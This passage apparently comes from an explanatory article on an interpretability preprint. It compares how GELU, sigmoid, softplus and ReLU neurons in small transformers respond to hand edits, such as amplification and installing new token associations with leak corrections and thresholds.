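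The fourth measure is the least precise because the search gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest possible set. Excluding predictions that the model still makes with every component at that position set to zero, the search found no set for 17 of 132 predictions with GELU and 46 of 132 with sigmoid. The difference between 8 and 12 may therefore mean little. The first measure varies between training runs, from 45 to 107 for GELU and from 9 to 44 for sigmoid, so the two ranges nearly overlap.

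GPT-2 and OPT-125M differ in the same direction as Oskin's GELU and ReLU models on all four measures, even though other people trained them with ordinary attention. This is evidence that the activation function has an effect, but GPT-2 and OPT also differ in training data and other details. The largest difference, in the number of components needed to trace inputs back, is also much smaller between these two models. Oskin's GELU model needed four times as many components as his ReLU model, whereas GPT-2 needed only 1.4 times as many as OPT.

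The negative tail isn't the main source of the many contributions that cancel each other. Reaching 90% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values takes 23,971 components in the GELU model, 16,403 in the softplus model and 13,851 in the sigmoid model. Softplus and sigmoid neurons never have negative activations, but they can still make negative contributions because their write vectors can point away from the predicted token. The ReLU model needs only 3,133 components, probably because its inactive neurons contribute nothing.

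### Amplifying a neuron

Oskin's simplest edit multiplies a component's activation by 2, 4 or 8. He checked whether this affected the tokens favoured by that component's write vector more than it affected the tokens favoured by other edited components. It did in 97% of edits in the GELU model and in all edits in the sigmoid model. The activation function makes little difference to this edit, because the edit scales whatever the neuron already outputs.

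In gated models, nearly half of the components that carry a prediction have negative activations, so this test has to account for sign. The share was only 4% in Oskin's ungated GELU model and zero in GPT-2. GELU's tail therefore seldom provides one of the largest direct contributions to a prediction, which is unsurprising because no neuron's output can fall below −0.17. Many small contributions could still add up, or affect the prediction through later layers.

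A second edit adds the direction for a chosen token to a neuron's write vector, so that the neuron promotes the token whenever it fires. This worked less well in GELU models. Across the four strengths Oskin tried, the largest increase in the token's score was 3.3 and 3.9 logits in two GELU models, and between 6.3 and 9.3 logits in the sigmoid and softplus models. As edits to GELU neurons got stronger, they eventually lowered the token's score and disturbed other predictions more.

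For the same effect on the chosen token, editing sigmoid and softplus neurons usually caused less disturbance elsewhere than editing GELU neurons, though one sigmoid model did worse than one of the GELU models. Oskin suggests that a GELU neuron has more unrelated roles, so an edit meant for one affects them all. This fits the readability results, but he compared only two or three training runs for each activation function.

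### Installing a new association

In the third edit, Oskin gave the model a new association, predicting token B after token A. He chose two common tokens at random and a spare neuron that was almost inactive on ordinary text. He set the neuron's read vector to the average MLP input for A, and its write vector to the direction that raises B's score. The edit needs no training because both vectors come from measurements of the model.

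In the GELU model, a typical edit moved B from rank 578 to rank 1 among the possible next tokens at positions where A occurred. Elsewhere, B's rank hardly changed, from 778 to 782. The model's average loss rose by 0.25%, from 3.173 to 3.181.

The other functions failed because their neurons don't switch off when A is absent. At a pre-activation of zero, GELU and ReLU output 0, but a sigmoid outputs 0.5 and softplus about 0.69, so an edited sigmoid or softplus neuron promotes B at every position. At positions away from A, the edit improved B's rank about twelvefold in the sigmoid model and eightfold in the softplus model. In the GELU model, B's rank changed by about 3%.

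The edited ReLU neuron distinguishes A well, responding about 40 times as strongly to it as to other tokens, compared with 60 times for the GELU neuron. But its output is only about a ninth as large as the GELU neuron's, so Oskin had to drive it nine times as hard to get the same effect, which also increased the damage elsewhere.

### Two corrections and the sign of what remains

When A is absent, the edited neuron still adds a nearly constant amount of its write vector. Oskin tried two ways of stopping this leak. In the first, he altered the write vectors of other neurons in the layer to subtract that amount. He could use only neurons whose activations hardly vary, because when he used every neuron in the layer, their combined output also reproduced the edited neuron's response to A, and the correction removed the edit.

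The second correction gives the neuron a threshold. The nearly constant part of the MLP's input again acts as a bias, lowering the pre-activation at all positions. If the pre-activation is then about −1 where A is absent, the neuron outputs about −0.16 with GELU, 0.27 with a sigmoid and 0.31 with softplus.

He tested both corrections with 23 pairs of tokens, at five depths and five strengths. He counted an edit as a success if B reached the top ten where A occurred, the model didn't promote B elsewhere, and the loss rose by less than 10%.

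| Function | No correction | Leak subtracted | Threshold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 25% | 32% | 75% | 67% |
| Sigmoid | 1% | 6% | 4% | 33% |
| Softplus | 0% | 9% | 1% | 27% |
| ReLU | 1% | 16% | 8% | 36% |

The threshold tripled GELU's success rate but barely helped the others. In the sigmoid model, it cut the neuron's average activation where A was absent from 0.42 to 0.004, but this was still positive, so the neuron still promoted B slightly there. In the GELU model, the average fell from 0.12 to −0.031. This small negative output suppressed B wherever A was absent, which kept the edit local. Adding the first correction as well lowered GELU's success rate from 75% to 67%, because it removed this suppression.

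The negative tail has a practical but rather specific advantage. An engineer who places a new neuron's resting point slightly below zero gets a weak "not here" signal along with the intended "here" signal. Oskin says that an edited GELU neuron is slightly negative away from its token even without a threshold, but the average of 0.12 in his larger test suggests otherwise. A few strongly positive positions could raise the average while most stay below zero. The clearest evidence for the tail comes from the neurons with a threshold.

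### How much of GELU's advantage comes from the tail

The rule for success favours GELU because it forbids promoting B where A is absent but allows suppressing B there, which is also a side effect. If B is a common word, making it less likely everywhere could harm unrelated predictions. The harm was small in these tests, since B's rank elsewhere typically changed by about 3% in the GELU model. Still, a rule that treated unwanted promotion and suppression alike would probably reduce GELU's lead.

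The tail also can't be the whole reason for GELU's lead. Oskin's two corrections together remove most of the constant output, positive or negative, that distinguishes the functions when A is absent, yet GELU still succeeds about twice as often as each of the others. The altered attention in the other models and the smaller outputs of sigmoid and ReLU neurons may contribute.

The gap between GELU and sigmoid models is also smaller when measured by the best edits than by success rates. When Oskin chose the best settings for each model, a GELU edit could bring B into the top ten while increasing loss by 0.0016, and a sigmoid edit with a threshold could do so while increasing it by 0.0020. Without the threshold, the sigmoid edit increased loss by 0.35. A sigmoid model can therefore take a new association with almost as little added loss, but the engineer has to adjust more settings and more attempts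 fail.

A fourth edit keeps a neuron's write vector and replaces its read vector, so that a different token triggers the same output. This worked far better on GELU neurons than on the others. In Oskin's measure of how far the output moved to the new token, GELU scored 2.94, softplus 0.36, ReLU 0.05 and sigmoid 0.002. Sigmoid does badly partly because its output can't exceed 1, however well the new read vector matches the input. GELU, like softplus, has no upper limit, so this result reflects the positive side of the curve at least as much as the negative tail.

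GELU neurons can also handle a condition involving two tokens. Oskin built an edit that promotes B only if the current token is A and a different token, C, appeared in the previous 48 tokens. An edited attention head marks positions that follow C, and a neuron combines this mark with the presence of A. The edit succeeded in 28 of 90 attempts in the GELU model and in 31 of 90 in the set-operator model, which is built to compute such combinations. The GELU version separated the right positions from the wrong ones more sharply. It never succeeded without the edited attention head.

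All of these editing results come from one author's preprint. Oskin repeated the amplification test on GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, where 94% to 97% of edits had the intended effect. He compared installed associations across activation functions in his own models, which have about 124 million parameters and no gates. In a gated model, the linear value could make a closed gate's small negative output positive, so an installed neuron might promote B in some places where GELU's tail would suppress it.
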